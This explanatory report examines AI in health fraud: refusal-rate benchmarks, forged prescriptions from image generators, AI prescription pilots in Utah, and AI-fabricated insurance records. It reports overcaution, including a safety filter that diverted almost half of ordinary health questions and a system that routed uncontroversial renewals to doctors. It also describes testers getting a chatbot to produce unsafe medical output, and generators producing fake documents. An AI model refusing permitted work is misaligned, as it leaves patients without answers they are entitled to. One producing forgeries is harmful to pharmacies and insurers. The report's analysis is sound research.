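A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up of harmful requests. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case, a medical misinformation benchmark on which one model was never fooled because it refused to answer almost anything.

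Chu and colleagues checked for blanket refusal by removing the harmful part from each request and submitting what was left. Eight of the ten generators, including ChatGPT 4o, then produced all 100 pictures. This rules out blanket refusal, but the harmless requests were very easy. A better check would include difficult legitimate requests, such as one for a poster warning teenagers about cigarettes.

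OpenAI (2025) tested the same generator on thousands of conversations in which outside experts had tried to get around the safeguards. With filters alone, the generator produced forbidden output for 4.5% of harmful requests and refused 5.9% of permitted ones. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests, forbidden output fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much harm the forbidden images would have done and how common each kind of request is.

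Harmless health questions are especially likely to trigger safety filters, because patients use the same words as people with worse intentions. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that looked for dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and passed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Adiniaev and colleagues entered 500 ordinary health questions from a public collection, and the filter diverted 243 of them (48.6%), including 89% of those about cancer. It diverted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips but not the same question about high blood pressure.

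This was not a refusal rate, since Opus 4.8 may have answered well and the researchers did not record its replies. Another 21 answers broke off partway, which could be worse for a patient who has read only the alarming half of an explanation. The filter was not meant to stop health falsehoods, and Anthropic changed the safeguards when it relaunched the model on 1 July. But a filter against miracle cures would have to check for words such as "cancer" and "cured", which were among the most likely to trigger this one.

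### What a refusal rate leaves out

A model's score depends largely on which requests are tested. Modi and colleagues used famous falsehoods, which doctors and journalists have refuted many times in the text that models learn from. Claims about a new supplement haven't been refuted this way, so a chatbot that refuses to say that vaccines cause autism may still praise the supplement. All the requests were in English. The tests also cover only requests for falsehoods, not honest questions from patients who get poor answers.

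The two 2026 studies also left out requests for forged documents such as prescriptions, medical certificates and invoices. The ChatGPT 4o image generator refused every harmful public health request from Chu and colleagues, but it has also reportedly made fake prescriptions. Both can be true, because a filter that detects the promotion of smoking would not necessarily flag a form with a drug name and a signature. OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 have no separate category for forged documents or false health claims. The nearest category, "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", had the highest failure rates of any, at 2.86% and 3.27%.

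Outside researchers could fill such gaps, but OpenAI's rules prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". If OpenAI applied this ban to academic studies, the public would have to rely more on tests whose categories the company chose.

Refusal rates for public websites are also a poor guide to how models behave when people run them themselves. Anyone with suitable hardware can download some models and use them without the developer's filters, account monitoring or knowledge. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which a user with some technical skill can weaken by training the model further. That safeguard may be weak to begin with. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that two older downloadable models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, produced 100% and 98% of the medical disinformation requested over repeated attempts.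 Chu and colleagues point out that companies' own services may also behave differently when a customer's software connects to them directly. A seller who wants thousands of advertisements would probably work that way.

The average refusal rate is a poor guide to how much protection the public has, because a seller needs only one system that complies. Claude had a perfect refusal score, but in November 2025 a seller it refused could have used any of four other popular chatbots.

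A refusal rate also does not measure what happens after publication. It counts outputs, so a false article that nobody reads counts as much as one that persuades a patient to stop chemotherapy. OECD's *AI Chatbots Generate and Spread Health Disinformation Due to Inadequate Safeguards* does not clearly separate false output from its effects. It lists the 2023 test as an "AI incident" with physical injury as the type of harm, although the chatbots wrote those posts for researchers and the study reports no injured patient.

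## Forged prescriptions and misled prescribing services

A forger can use a fake prescription image from a generator such as ChatGPT's only if a pharmacy accepts pictures as proof that a doctor ordered the medicine. Some pharmacies do, but others require a paper prescription, a phone call or an electronic record, each of which has its own weakness.

### From the prescriber to the pharmacy

A doctor who prescribes on paper signs a form and gives it to the patient, who takes it to a pharmacy. The pharmacist reads it and may call the doctor or look up the patient's earlier medicines before dispensing the drug. Someone can forge a prescription by changing the quantity on a genuine form, filling in a stolen blank or printing a complete fake. An image generator may help with the layout of a complete fake, but the forger still needs convincing paper and someone to present it at the pharmacy.

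Some online pharmacies ask customers to upload a photo of their prescription. An employee or a program reads it, and the pharmacy ships the medicine. Because the pharmacy never handles the paper, a forger can upload an AI-generated image without printing anything. Customers also keep the original, so they can upload a genuine prescription again, to the same site or another.

With an electronic prescription, the doctor logs in to a medical records system and sends the order to the pharmacy or to a central server. The patient has no document to alter, so a forger needs the doctor's login rather than a realistic picture. PAAS National's *DEA Alert*, a notice to American pharmacies about a warning from the Drug Enforcement Administration, explains that criminals with stolen logins can quickly send thousands of false prescriptions across the country. It cites a 26-year-old from Florida who pleaded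 guilty in December 2024 to wire fraud and aggravated identity theft and got two and a half years in prison.

False electronic prescriptions can be harder to notice than paper ones because an order sent from a real doctor's account has no ink or handwriting to inspect. PAAS National's *Electronic Prescription Fraud* lists the familiar warning signs on paper, which include ink in different colours, instructions that don't follow medical shorthand, and a form that "looks too good".

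American pharmacies also take some prescriptions by telephone. In August 2026, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a Chicago man accused of posing as about 60 real doctors in more than 3,300 calls to about 261 pharmacies. He allegedly made the calls for paying customers between January 2023 and March 2026, according to Becker's ASC's *Chicago man charged with stealing physicians’ identities to fraudulently obtain GLP-1 drugs*. If the charges are true, he needed little more than a telephone and the doctors' names and identification numbers.

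Rules about what counts as a prescription can make forged images useless. According to DeutschesApothekenPortal, a German website for pharmacists, a faxed private prescription is not enough to dispense a medicine because it is neither a paper prescription nor a valid electronic one. A private prescription from an online doctor needs a qualified electronic signature, which the doctor can create only after a suitable provider has confirmed their identity. Pharmacists can check this signature in an ordinary PDF reader, and an AI-generated imitation of an ink signature would fail the check.

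### Fake prescriptions from ChatGPT's image generator

OpenAI's 4o image generator, released in March 2025, could put legible text into pictures, whereas earlier generators had usually garbled text. Users soon tried making fake documents with it. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, posted a fake receipt from a real San Francisco steakhouse. He also used the generator to make a prescription for the antidepressant Zoloft, according to Futurism's *OpenAI's New Image Generator Is Incredible for Creating Fraudulent Documents* (2025).

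The article wrongly calls Zoloft a controlled substance. Zoloft requires a prescription in the United States, but it is not one of the drugs that the law restricts more tightly because people may abuse them or become dependent on them. The generator might have made an opioid prescription just as readily, but this example does not show that it did.

*ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier*, in The Decoder, describes another user who posted generated prescriptions, bank transfers, university degrees and flight cancellations. People could already forge these with image-editing software, but The Decoder argues that the new tool lets anyone do in a few seconds what used to take an expert hours.

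Both users were demonstrating what the tool could do. Neither article reports that anyone tried to get medicine from a pharmacy with one of these prescriptions. The AI Incident Database entry *OpenAI's 4o Model Allegedly Used to Generate Fake Receipts and Prescriptions* lists pharmacists among the parties allegedly harmed, but it is based on two articles about the generator's abilities.

By 3 April, only days after the first demonstrations, researchers and security companies interviewed for Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025) had not seen any clear case of fraudsters using pictures from the new generator. This is little evidence about what happened later.

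Axios also tested the generator and found its safeguards uneven. The generator refused to copy a New Jersey driver's licence but offered to make a generic identity card. It readily produced a document showing that Apple had hired someone as a software engineer. Its first receipt from a coffee chain was unconvincing, with no logo and a false address, but further requests improved it. OpenAI told Axios that it wanted to give users creative freedom, and that it monitored images and acted on those that broke its rules.

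Das wrote that too many "real-world verification flows" accept images as proof, and that the era of doing so is over. He was right about the weakness but overstated the consequences, since a pharmacy that receives electronic prescriptions from doctors is no more exposed than before. The Decoder expects the most trouble where organisations make only cursory checks, such as on small compensation claims and in first screenings of job applicants. A pharmacy that ships medicines after a glance at an uploaded picture would be similarly vulnerable.

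### Online pharmacies in India

Reports from India describe pharmacies accepting AI-generated prescriptions. After the Times of India investigated the practice, the All India Organisation of Chemists and Druggists (AIOCD), a trade association, raised the newspaper's findings in a February 2026 letter to Prime Minister Narendra Modi. According to a summary of the letter in *AIOCD Flags AI-Generated Fake Prescriptions* (Roy, 2026), the association wrote that certain online platforms were accepting AI-generated prescriptions, often with invented hospital names, and using them to sell antibiotics, opioids, psychotropic drugs and even banned medicines.

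The association argued that online platforms find it practically impossible to tell such forgeries from genuine prescriptions. But a pharmacy can check whether the hospital named on a prescription exists, even if it can't tell that the image is AI-made. If the reports are right, some platforms failed to make this check, which would have worked just as well against a forgery made by hand.

As Roy summarises it, the letter doesn't name a platform or give the number of orders the investigation covered. The association that wrote it also has an interest in the matter, because it represents shops that compete with online pharmacies. It asked the government to close illegal platforms and withdraw two notifications that, in its view, gave them legal cover. It also asked that law-abiding shops not be penalised for technological fraud beyond their control.

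In the spring, the association and two regional groups called a nationwide closure of medical shops for 20 May. They said more than 1.24 million shops and distributors would take part, Deccan Chronicle reports. They complained that fake prescriptions and illegal online pharmacies threatened public health and small medical shops.

The association's commercial motive is a good reason to check its claim that websites are careless and shops are careful. A test by the magazine Outlook supports the claim. In Outlook's *Easy Pills, Fast Delivery*, a single user bought thousands of milligrams of painkillers and antibiotics online in under a day. All the drugs were on a list of medicines whose sales pharmacies must record. Physical shops were much stricter when reporters visited and pretended to have lost their prescription. Apollo, one of the online sellers, called the purchases an aberration and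 said its system was robust.

In September 2026, however, the news outlet Madhyamam reported a survey in which 64% of consumers said chemists rarely asked for a doctor's prescription. The Indian health ministry had just published a draft rule that would put medicine sales in shops under camera surveillance. The survey is compatible with the earlier finding if shops are careful with closely monitored drugs and relaxed about the rest. Either way, it makes it hard to treat ordinary shops as a reliable barrier.

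*AI-denerated fake prescriptions fuel misuse of antibiotics, psychotropic drugs* (Gopal, 2026) cites staff of the drug control administration in the southern state of Telangana, who have a less obvious commercial interest. They said that people frequently use the same AI-made prescription several times on different platforms. The article does not name the officials or give a number of cases. It also quotes local chemists' complaints about websites, but senior doctors told Gopal that some owners of small shops cannot recognise an AI-made prescription either.

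Forgers gain a considerable advantage by reusing the same picture of a prescription. If ten pharmacies each stop nine out of ten forgeries, and their checks are independent, a forger who sends the same picture to all ten has about a 65% chance of getting it past at least one. A shared record that marks each prescription as used would help prevent this and would also stop people from reusing genuine prescriptions.

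Many buyers may not need a forged prescription. LSHTM, a public health university in London, notes in a policy brief that India's online pharmacies have grown during prolonged regulatory uncertainty, and that there are concerns about sales of prescription-only medicines without a prescription. According to Gopal's *10 minutes delivery and 30 second RX, quick commerce platforms deliver medicines* (2026), some delivery apps offer customers without a prescription a free on-call doctor, who issues one within about 30 seconds. An AI-made prescription is most useful to someone such a doctor would refuse, on a site that requires an upload but does not check it.

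One of the association's proposals, that the government prohibit the use of "AI or any digital tool" to generate prescriptions, could make forgery easier. Read literally, it would ban the software doctors use to issue electronic prescriptions and push them back towards documents that forgers can imitate. The ban would probably have little effect on forgers, who already break the law.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the case under the title *AI-Generated Fake Prescriptions Enable Illegal Online Drug Sales in India*, but its summary rests on the association's warning, so it isn't a second source. The newspaper's investigation and the officials' remarks make it likely that some Indian platforms have accepted AI-made prescriptions. They don't show how often this happens or how many of those buyers would otherwise have got the drug with an old prescription or without one.

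### A fake clinic in Berlin

On 10 September 2026, *Hochpreiser-Rezepte* ("prescriptions for expensive medicines"), on the pharmacy news site Apotheke Adhoc, described a recent case in Berlin. Forgers had faked a prescription and the website of the clinic where the supposed doctor worked. Anyone who phoned the clinic reached a woman who confirmed that she had prescribed the medicine, so the forgers appear to have defeated the check that should have exposed them. Criminal investigators have taken up the case.

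Calling the prescriber normally exposes a forged prescription because the forger can't control who answers. The check fails if the pharmacist takes the phone number from the forged prescription or a fake website, so the number has to come from an independent source.

The link to AI rests on the news site's own description, which calls the case AI-assisted forgery in the headline and opens by saying that AI makes life easier for forgers too. The forgery involved a false document, a false website and a woman on the telephone, all of which were possible long before generative AI. A language model could have written the website quickly, and a voice generator could conceivably have answered the phone, but the woman may just as well have been an accomplice. The case is good evidence that forgers can prepare for a pharmacist's call, but what AI contributed remains unclear.

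Other German cases show that criminals have reasons to forge prescriptions even without AI. In November, Apotheke Adhoc's *Mehr als 100 gefälschte Rezepte* reported that prosecutors in Munich had charged three men, aged 28 to 43, over more than 100 forgeries. The men allegedly used a flat in Potsdam as a workshop, ordered costly medicines such as weight-loss injections from pharmacies, and resold them on the black market. A court has yet to decide whether the case will go to trial. The reported charges concern forged documents and do not mention AI.

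Germany also has a problem with forged paper prescriptions, even though a more secure electronic option exists. In April, the association of health-insurance doctors in Schleswig-Holstein (KVSH) passed on insurers' warning that forgeries of the standard paper form were increasing. KVSH's *Rezeptfälschungen verhindern* (2026) asks doctors to prescribe medicines only electronically, because electronic prescriptions have so far been almost forgery-proof. The drugs most often affected include the opioids oxycodone, fentanyl and tilidine, as well as semaglutide and tirzepatide.

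Forgers can still print paper prescriptions after a doctor switches to electronic ones, and as long as pharmacies accept both, forgers can choose whichever is easier to fake. Apotheke Adhoc's *„Anzeige in jedem Fall“* reported in June that the number of forged paper prescriptions had not fallen despite the introduction of electronic ones. Pharmacists and state police in Baden-Württemberg had started a poster campaign and wanted every forgery reported to the police. The continued use of paper is enough to explain why the problem persists, though better image generators might contribute to it.

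### Organised forgery in Ohio

The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Fraudulent Prescription Alert* (August 2026) warned of an organised criminal network that was trying to obtain the opioid oxycodone, mainly from pharmacies inside grocery stores in six cities, including Cleveland, Columbus and Cincinnati. The alert is a useful comparison because it describes computer-made prescriptions but does not mention AI.

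All the prescriptions were "computer generated on prescription paper". Anyone with a word processor and a printer can make a computer-generated form, and nothing in the alert suggests that the network needed AI to do it.

The network's other needs were harder to meet with software. It needed the right kind of paper, cash to pay for the drugs, and people to go into the pharmacies. It generally sent young women, who often showed driver's licences from other states when staff asked for identification. An image generator might have saved some time on the forgeries, but it would not have replaced the people presenting them, who ran the greatest risk of arrest.

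Most of the warning signs in the alert concern the people involved rather than how the prescription looks. Someone other than the patient comes to the counter and pays in cash with a discount card, and the patient has never used the pharmacy and has no history in the state's prescription monitoring database. A more realistic forgery would not remove any of these signs. An online pharmacy that sees only an uploaded picture would miss several of them, although it could still check the patient's history if it had access to the database.

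The alert doesn't give the number of forgeries or of pharmacies that dispensed the drug, so it can't show whether forgers without AI succeed more or less often than those with it. It does show that an organised group could run such a scheme in several cities with tools that have been available for decades, so a rise in forged prescriptions would be poor evidence of a rise in AI use.

### Services that write the prescription

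A person who deceives the prescriber doesn't need to forge a prescription. If an online service accepts a false weight or an invented symptom, it issues a genuine one. Calling the prescriber or checking an electronic signature won't reveal the deception, because the prescriber will confirm the prescription and the signature will be valid. The deception has to come to light before the service issues the prescription, through an examination, the patient's records or a doctor's suspicion.

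This weakness does not depend on AI. In the UK, for example, many online pharmacies have sold restricted drugs without proper checks to customers who only filled in an online questionnaire. AI may replace the person who reads the answers.

In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system handle routine prescription renewals. The system comes from Doctronic, which states in its disclaimers that its "AI doctor" does not practise medicine. Utah runs the pilot under a programme that lets officials waive certain laws for AI companies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, patients confirm their identity and answer a chatbot's questions about their prescriptions and medical history. The system then checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise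 it passes the patient to one of the company's doctors.

A second pilot began on 5 October with a Nolla Health system that can issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot's terms that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* describes further limits on Doctronic.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
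|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew an existing prescription, without changing the dose | Issue a new prescription for acne |
| Permitted drugs | A fixed list of 190 at the start; Utah has since removed several | A short list of treatments applied to the skin |
| Controlled substances | Excluded | Not applicable to a list of acne treatments |
| Review by doctors | Every order in the first phase; the company planned to move to automatic renewals | Approval of every prescription for the first 100 patients, review afterwards up to the 500th, then a weekly sample |

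Doctronic's strongest protection against fraud is probably its requirement for an earlier prescription. A patient can lie to a chatbot about having taken a drug for years, but the lie should fail if the system's database has no record of the prescription. The Inquirer describes a national pharmacy database, while MedCity News refers to the state's prescription database. The difference matters for patients who have moved or fill prescriptions in several states, but both accounts describe a record that the patient did not supply.

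Excluding controlled substances rules out drugs such as oxycodone, which the Ohio network wanted. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, said of the remaining drugs, "I don't know that there's a large black market for statins" (drugs that lower cholesterol). His point is fair for statins, but German forgers seek out semaglutide and tirzepatide, which are not controlled substances in the United States either. The fixed list and the requirement for an earlier prescription have to prevent misuse of medicines like these.

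In January, testers from the security company Mindgard got Doctronic's public chatbot to produce unsafe medical output. Pavelle replied that such text "doesn't authorize a prescription". Doctronic said the Utah system was structurally different from the public chatbot and could only renew what a doctor had already prescribed. Utah's AI office also said the findings did not reflect the system in the pilot.

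The company's defence is reasonable if ordinary software enforces the limits, because then nothing the chatbot writes can add a drug to the list. But the evidence for this defence comes mostly from the company itself. Mindgard said it could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Mindgard also has a commercial interest, because it sells tools for finding such weaknesses. An independent test of the system that actually sends the renewals would be better evidence than either company's statements.

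Doctors have worried more about harm to honest patients than about fraud. In March, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot, citing side effects and drug interactions. The board's head, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, pointed out that the original drug list included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The patient might not know about the ulcer or think to mention it. Checking the prescription database stops patients from inventing a history, but it would not catch this problem because the database would still show a valid prescription.

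Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, said that Doctronic had so far been too cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. The state has removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, in response to safety concerns. When the Inquirer reported on the pilot in July, the only publication about Doctronic's technology was a paper by the company's scientists. It found that the system's diagnoses matched those of doctors in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. That figure doesn't measure whether the system can judge if a renewal is safe or notice a false answer.

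Nolla's system has a harder task in one respect, because a new prescription has no earlier one to rely on and depends more on what the patient provides. The short list of skin treatments limits both the reward for lying and the likely harm. Review by doctors may catch the AI's poor decisions, but it protects less well against deception, because a doctor who reads the same false answers may well approve the same prescription. Once doctors review only a weekly sample, they may never see most patients' answers.

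## Falsified health insurance claims

Health insurers usually decide whether to pay based on a short claim that lists the patient, the service and the price. The medical records stay with the clinic unless somebody asks for them, so a fraudster doesn't always need a convincing document to get paid. In the American cases that have ended in guilty pleas, fraudsters used AI mainly when insurers wanted proof.

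### From bill to payment

To bill Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for disabled people, a clinic, laboratory or equipment supplier enrols and promises not to submit false claims. After providing a service, it submits the patient's Medicare number, a code for the service and the amount charged. It must keep the supporting records for at least six years and three months after payment, in case anyone asks for them.

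Medicare has to pay claims within a fixed period, so it has often paid first and tried to recover the money later. Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud*, call this "pay and chase". Medicare began checking for fraud before payment in 2011. CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, announced that it had withheld $4.41 billion from a single scheme and placed it in escrow, but private insurers that top up Medicare's cover had still paid out about $900 million.

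Many Medicare patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed monthly sum per member. These plans pay their members' claims and have their own fraud investigators.

Travel insurance often works the other way round. A traveller who falls ill abroad may pay the hospital, then claim a refund by sending the insurer the bill and a medical certificate. Because these documents arrive with the claim, a forged one can affect it from the start.

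### Patients, providers and marketers

A patient who invents an illness or overstates the length of a hospital stay in an insurance claim needs paperwork that seems to come from a hospital. The insurer can detect the fraud by checking with the hospital.

A provider that bills for care it never gave needs a real patient's name and insurance number, but may never have to show a record. Asking the provider about the claim is little use because it is lying, so it is better to ask the patient.

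Laboratories and equipment suppliers may pay marketers to find customers. A dishonest marketer can profit without billing the insurer, by selling these companies stolen patient identities and false evidence that the patients wanted the product. The buyer may be an accomplice or another victim.

Amador Medina and colleagues point out that most documented fraud losses come from providers and organised criminal groups. Political debate in the United States tends to focus instead on patients who claim benefits they are not entitled to.

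### The Medicare consent recordings

From April 2022, Medicare paid for up to eight home Covid-19 tests a month for each patient who asked for them. Suppliers had to keep a record of the request. A month's tests for one patient brought in little money (in the examples prosecutors give, a laboratory billed $120 and received $94.08), so a large fraud needed many patients and a record showing that each had asked for tests.

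A grand jury in Illinois indicted five people on 5 June 2025 over an alleged scheme to obtain and sell Medicare numbers. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Ruknuddin “Rick” Charolia* (2025) sets out the charges. Charolia owned Hello International Marketing Solutions, a call centre in Pakistan, and his co-defendant Aamir Ali Arif part-owned a related company. Prosecutors allege that the two men obtained the numbers by hacking websites, copying data from public ones and advertising free health products that did not exist, then sold them to American laboratories and equipment suppliers, some of which the defendants secretly controlled through front owners.

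According to the indictment, the group used AI to help fabricate records and recordings in which patients seemed to agree to receive test kits. The US Department of Justice's summary, *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in Charges Against 324 Individuals*, states that the group "sometimes" used AI to fake the consent.

The figure usually cited for the case, about $703 million, is the total billed in the alleged scheme, including for genetic tests and equipment such as knee and back braces. Medicare and the private plans paid about $418.6 million of it. The main fraud charges link AI only to the test kits, and a separate conspiracy charge also links it to equipment. Neither links it to genetic tests, and the indictment contains no estimate of how much of the billing was supported by AI-made records.

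News reports often miss this distinction. Recamara (2026), in *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*, writes that the defendants sold the recordings alongside stolen data to support the whole $703 million. Amador Medina and colleagues depart even further from what prosecutors allege by mentioning the recordings in the same sentence as $1.17 billion in telemedicine and genetic testing claims.

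The recordings were probably meant to reassure laboratories that were buying the patient data and to satisfy auditors later. Medicare may well have paid most of the claims without anyone listening to a recording. The defendants allegedly warned front owners of laboratories that they might have to leave the country if an insurer audited them, which suggests the defendants had limited confidence in the fake evidence.

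No court has ruled on these allegations. HHS-OIG's *Ruknuddin “Rick” Charolia*, a notice from the US health department's inspector general, still listed Charolia as wanted in September 2026 and possibly in Pakistan. The Jerusalem Post also names three of his co-defendants as fugitives, but not the fourth, Aamir Ali Arif. It reports that the government seized about $44.7 million from related bank accounts. A trial of the other four defendants is unlikely while they remain abroad.

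In June 2026, prosecutors in the same district brought a similar case against an Illinois man, described in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Amirali Bhimani*. They allege that Bhimani sold laboratories patient data and fake recordings of consent, and that he understood from the person who supplied the recordings that AI had made them. The laboratories billed Medicare about $342 million and received about $240 million. At $94.08 a claim, those payments would cover roughly 2.5 million claims. Prosecutors don't say how many recordings existed, but nobody could have hired actors to record that many calls.

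The Bhimani case is more closely connected with AI than the Charolia case, because all the money in it concerns test kits. Some laboratory owners may have been deceived too, since they allegedly received false tracking numbers for kits that were never shipped. These allegations are also unproven. Adding the two cases' totals together could count some claims twice, because both cases cover test kits billed by Illinois laboratories in the first half of 2023.

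This kind of fraud may not have required fake voices. The US Department of Justice has charged two other men over laboratories that allegedly billed Medicare about $227 million for test kits and received $136 million. Its announcement does not mention AI.

### Convictions for AI-made records

The cases in which defendants have admitted using AI, or a court has found that they did, are much smaller.

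| Case | Period of the fraud | Money obtained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Jefferson and Lester Brown, Minnesota | February 2022 to June 2025 | About $3.5 million, for some 230 clients | Guilty pleas, February 2026 |
| Four men behind Brilliant Minds Services, Minnesota | April 2022 to April 2025 | About $2.2 million, for some 350 clients | Guilty pleas, July 2026 |
| A man in his twenties, Busan, South Korea | About a year from July 2024 | 150 million won (roughly $100,000) in 11 payments | Two years in prison, December 2025 |

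Both Minnesota cases concern a programme under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The programme paid businesses to help people with disabilities find and keep housing, so the false records described housing support rather than medical treatment. Jefferson and Brown, who called themselves "The Housing Guys", travelled from Philadelphia to recruit clients at homeless shelters and billed for help they never gave. When insurers asked for evidence, the pair made up e-mails about the clients and had ChatGPT write client notes, according to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026).

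Brown generally kept no client notes, though the rules required them, and Jefferson invented employees to sign his, according to the IRS's *Six additional defendants charged, one defendant pleads guilty in ongoing fraud schemes*. FOX 9's *'Fraud tourists' plead guilty to Minnesota Medicaid scheme* reports that Brown also admitted in court to using ChatGPT to inflate his billing. His plea deal calls for three and a half to four and a half years in prison.

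The US Department of Justice's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud* describes how the men behind Brilliant Minds Services signed up clients, did nothing for them and used ChatGPT to fabricate records when asked for documentation.

Both frauds began months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the chatbot cannot have made them possible. It may have prolonged them, but it is unclear from the announcements whether the insurers believed the notes. Minnesota suspended payments to Jefferson's and Brown's businesses in the summer of 2025. Interviewing a few dozen clients would have been a better test than any document, although people living in shelters can be hard to find.

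A man in South Korea submitted forged medical documents with his insurance claims. He photographed a genuine hospital certificate, uploaded it to ChatGPT and asked it to extend the dates of his stay, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Created Medical Certificates with ChatGPT and Demanded Insurance Payouts*. He also forged papers about an acquaintance's supposed football injury. The hospital's admission records would have shown that the dates were false, but the insurers paid 11 times.

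His case comes closest to fitting the prediction that AI would bring newcomers into fraud. He needed neither image-editing skills nor an accomplice at the hospital, but the newspaper does not report whether he had forged anything before.

Companies with a programmer could already automate false records without a language model. WCBM's *NYC Doctor Pleads Guilty to $24M COVID Testing Fraud Scheme* describes software written by staff at the clinic company ClearMD. The software combined real measurements, such as temperature, with physical examinations that never took place. If the full results of a combined virus test were missing, it entered the influenza result as negative. The US Department of Justice's *CEO of Health Care Software Company Sentenced for $1B Fraud Conspiracy* concerns a platform that produced false doctors' orders. Its operator was sentenced to 15 years in prison. A language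 model gives a small business some of this ability without a programmer.

AI can also be used to sign patients up for insurance they never asked for. Amador Medina and colleagues describe an August 2025 enforcement action against Troy Health, which had used an AI platform to enrol more than 300 Medicare patients in a single day without their knowledge. They call it the Justice Department's first action over AI fraud in health care, though the Charolia indictment came two months earlier. The case involved no invented treatment, but the speed of the enrolments shows what automation adds better than a few pages of false notes do.

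### Travel claims and pictures of injuries

The recent convictions give little sign that fraudsters are using AI-made medical documents to deceive travel insurers. Travel insurance still looks like an easy target, because a British or American insurer may struggle to check a bill from a small hospital overseas.

Daniel Thomas, from Reading in England, was sentenced to four and a half years in prison in September 2026 for claiming more than £300,000 with false identities and fabricated documents. In one claim, he alleged that he and his family had caught salmonella. Insurance Edge's *Jail Time For Insurance Fraudster Who Claimed 300K* (2026) dates the claims from October 2020 to February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The City of London Police announced a guilty plea in June over fabricated medical documents from the Caribbean, without mentioning AI. Peterson's *Taunton man sentenced for bilking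 insurance companies* (2025) also does not mention AI in its account of a Massachusetts man who was sentenced to 27 months for inventing more than $1 million in medical expenses abroad.

Some travel insurance fraud depends little on the quality of the forgeries. Insurance Journal's *Eight Sentenced in $1.2M Travel Insurance Fraud Scheme* (2026) describes a claims handler who arranged for false medical claims to be submitted to her own employer and then approved them.

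Recorded travel insurance fraud has risen in Britain, but the figures do not count the use of AI, so they cannot establish whether it caused the rise. Police received 102 referrals in the five years to June 2026, compared with 57 in the equivalent period reported in 2022, according to Insurance Business' *How a drugs trafficking probe unravelled a £300,000 insurance fraud*. The earlier period included the worst of the pandemic, when far fewer people travelled. Insurers detected about 2,020 fraudulent travel claims in 2024, up 97% in a year, according to the trade journal ITIJ. The conference speaker who cited that increase named AI-generated content as one of the fraudsters' main methods, but warned that the rise started from a small number and that much fraud goes undetected.

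Warnings about edited photographs mostly concern property. The law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) illustrates the risk with images in which AI exaggerates damage to a car and a water stain. It suggests asking for photographs from several angles or inspecting the damage by live video. These checks work for a car that is still damaged, but not for food poisoning that ended before the traveller flew home. For such a claim, it is more useful to ask for original documents by post, which the firm also suggests, or to call the hospital. AI can make convincing X-rays, but there seems to be no reported conviction over a fake scan or a fake picture of an injury.

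### Is AI-made insurance fraud surging?

The largest figures in articles about AI and insurance fraud cover all health care fraud, not only fraud that uses AI. Recamara cites an estimate of up to $480 billion a year from the National Health Care Anti-Fraud Association and one of about $105 billion from another group. Amador Medina and colleagues put fraud at 3% to 10% of health spending, or $59 billion to $84 billion, but the dollar range doesn't match the percentages, since 10% of spending would be more than three times 3% of it. These estimates differ too much to show a change of a few billion dollars, whatever its cause.

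Amador Medina and colleagues cite growth rates from the security industry, which sells protection against the attacks it counts. They report that deepfake fraud rose by more than 700% worldwide between early 2024 and early 2025, and that voice attacks on insurers rose by 475%. These figures may be accurate, but a vendor that goes from 2 cases to 16 can also report growth of 700%. The first figure covers fraud in all industries and the second covers attacks on insurers, so neither specifically measures false health claims.

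One vendor, Pindrop, told the Pittsburgh news outlet TribLive that some health insurers it serves had received 15,000 automated calls in a couple of months. A clinic might use an automated caller to ask about a genuine claim. Pindrop did not say how many of the calls were attempts at fraud or how many of those attempts succeeded.

The Justice Department wrote of a "burgeoning trend" when it announced the second set of Minnesota pleas. The two Minnesota frauds together took about $5.7 million, while the department's national crackdown in June 2026 involved more than $6.5 billion in alleged false claims, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Attorney Andrew S. Boutros Announces Charges Against Two Chicago-Area Defendants* (2026). Bhimani's case accounts for $342 million of that. In the other case in the same announcement, prosecutors allege that a counselling company created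 fake medical records and received about $75 million from Medicaid, but they don't mention AI. The crackdown totals also don't show how the amount of fraud changes from year to year. The 2025 crackdown covered $14.6 billion and 324 defendants, and the 2026 one covered less than half the money but 455 defendants.

Insurers in Pennsylvania, which see far more claims than prosecutors do, give differing accounts of AI-generated fraud. Kurt Spear, who runs financial investigations at the insurer Highmark, told TribLive that the industry had expected criminals to use AI against it and "now we're starting to see that". A spokesperson for UPMC, which runs hospitals and a health insurer, said it had not seen a significant number of AI-generated attempts. Pennsylvania's Department of Human Services, which runs the state's Medicaid programme, hadn't either, though its staff occasionally get fake calls.

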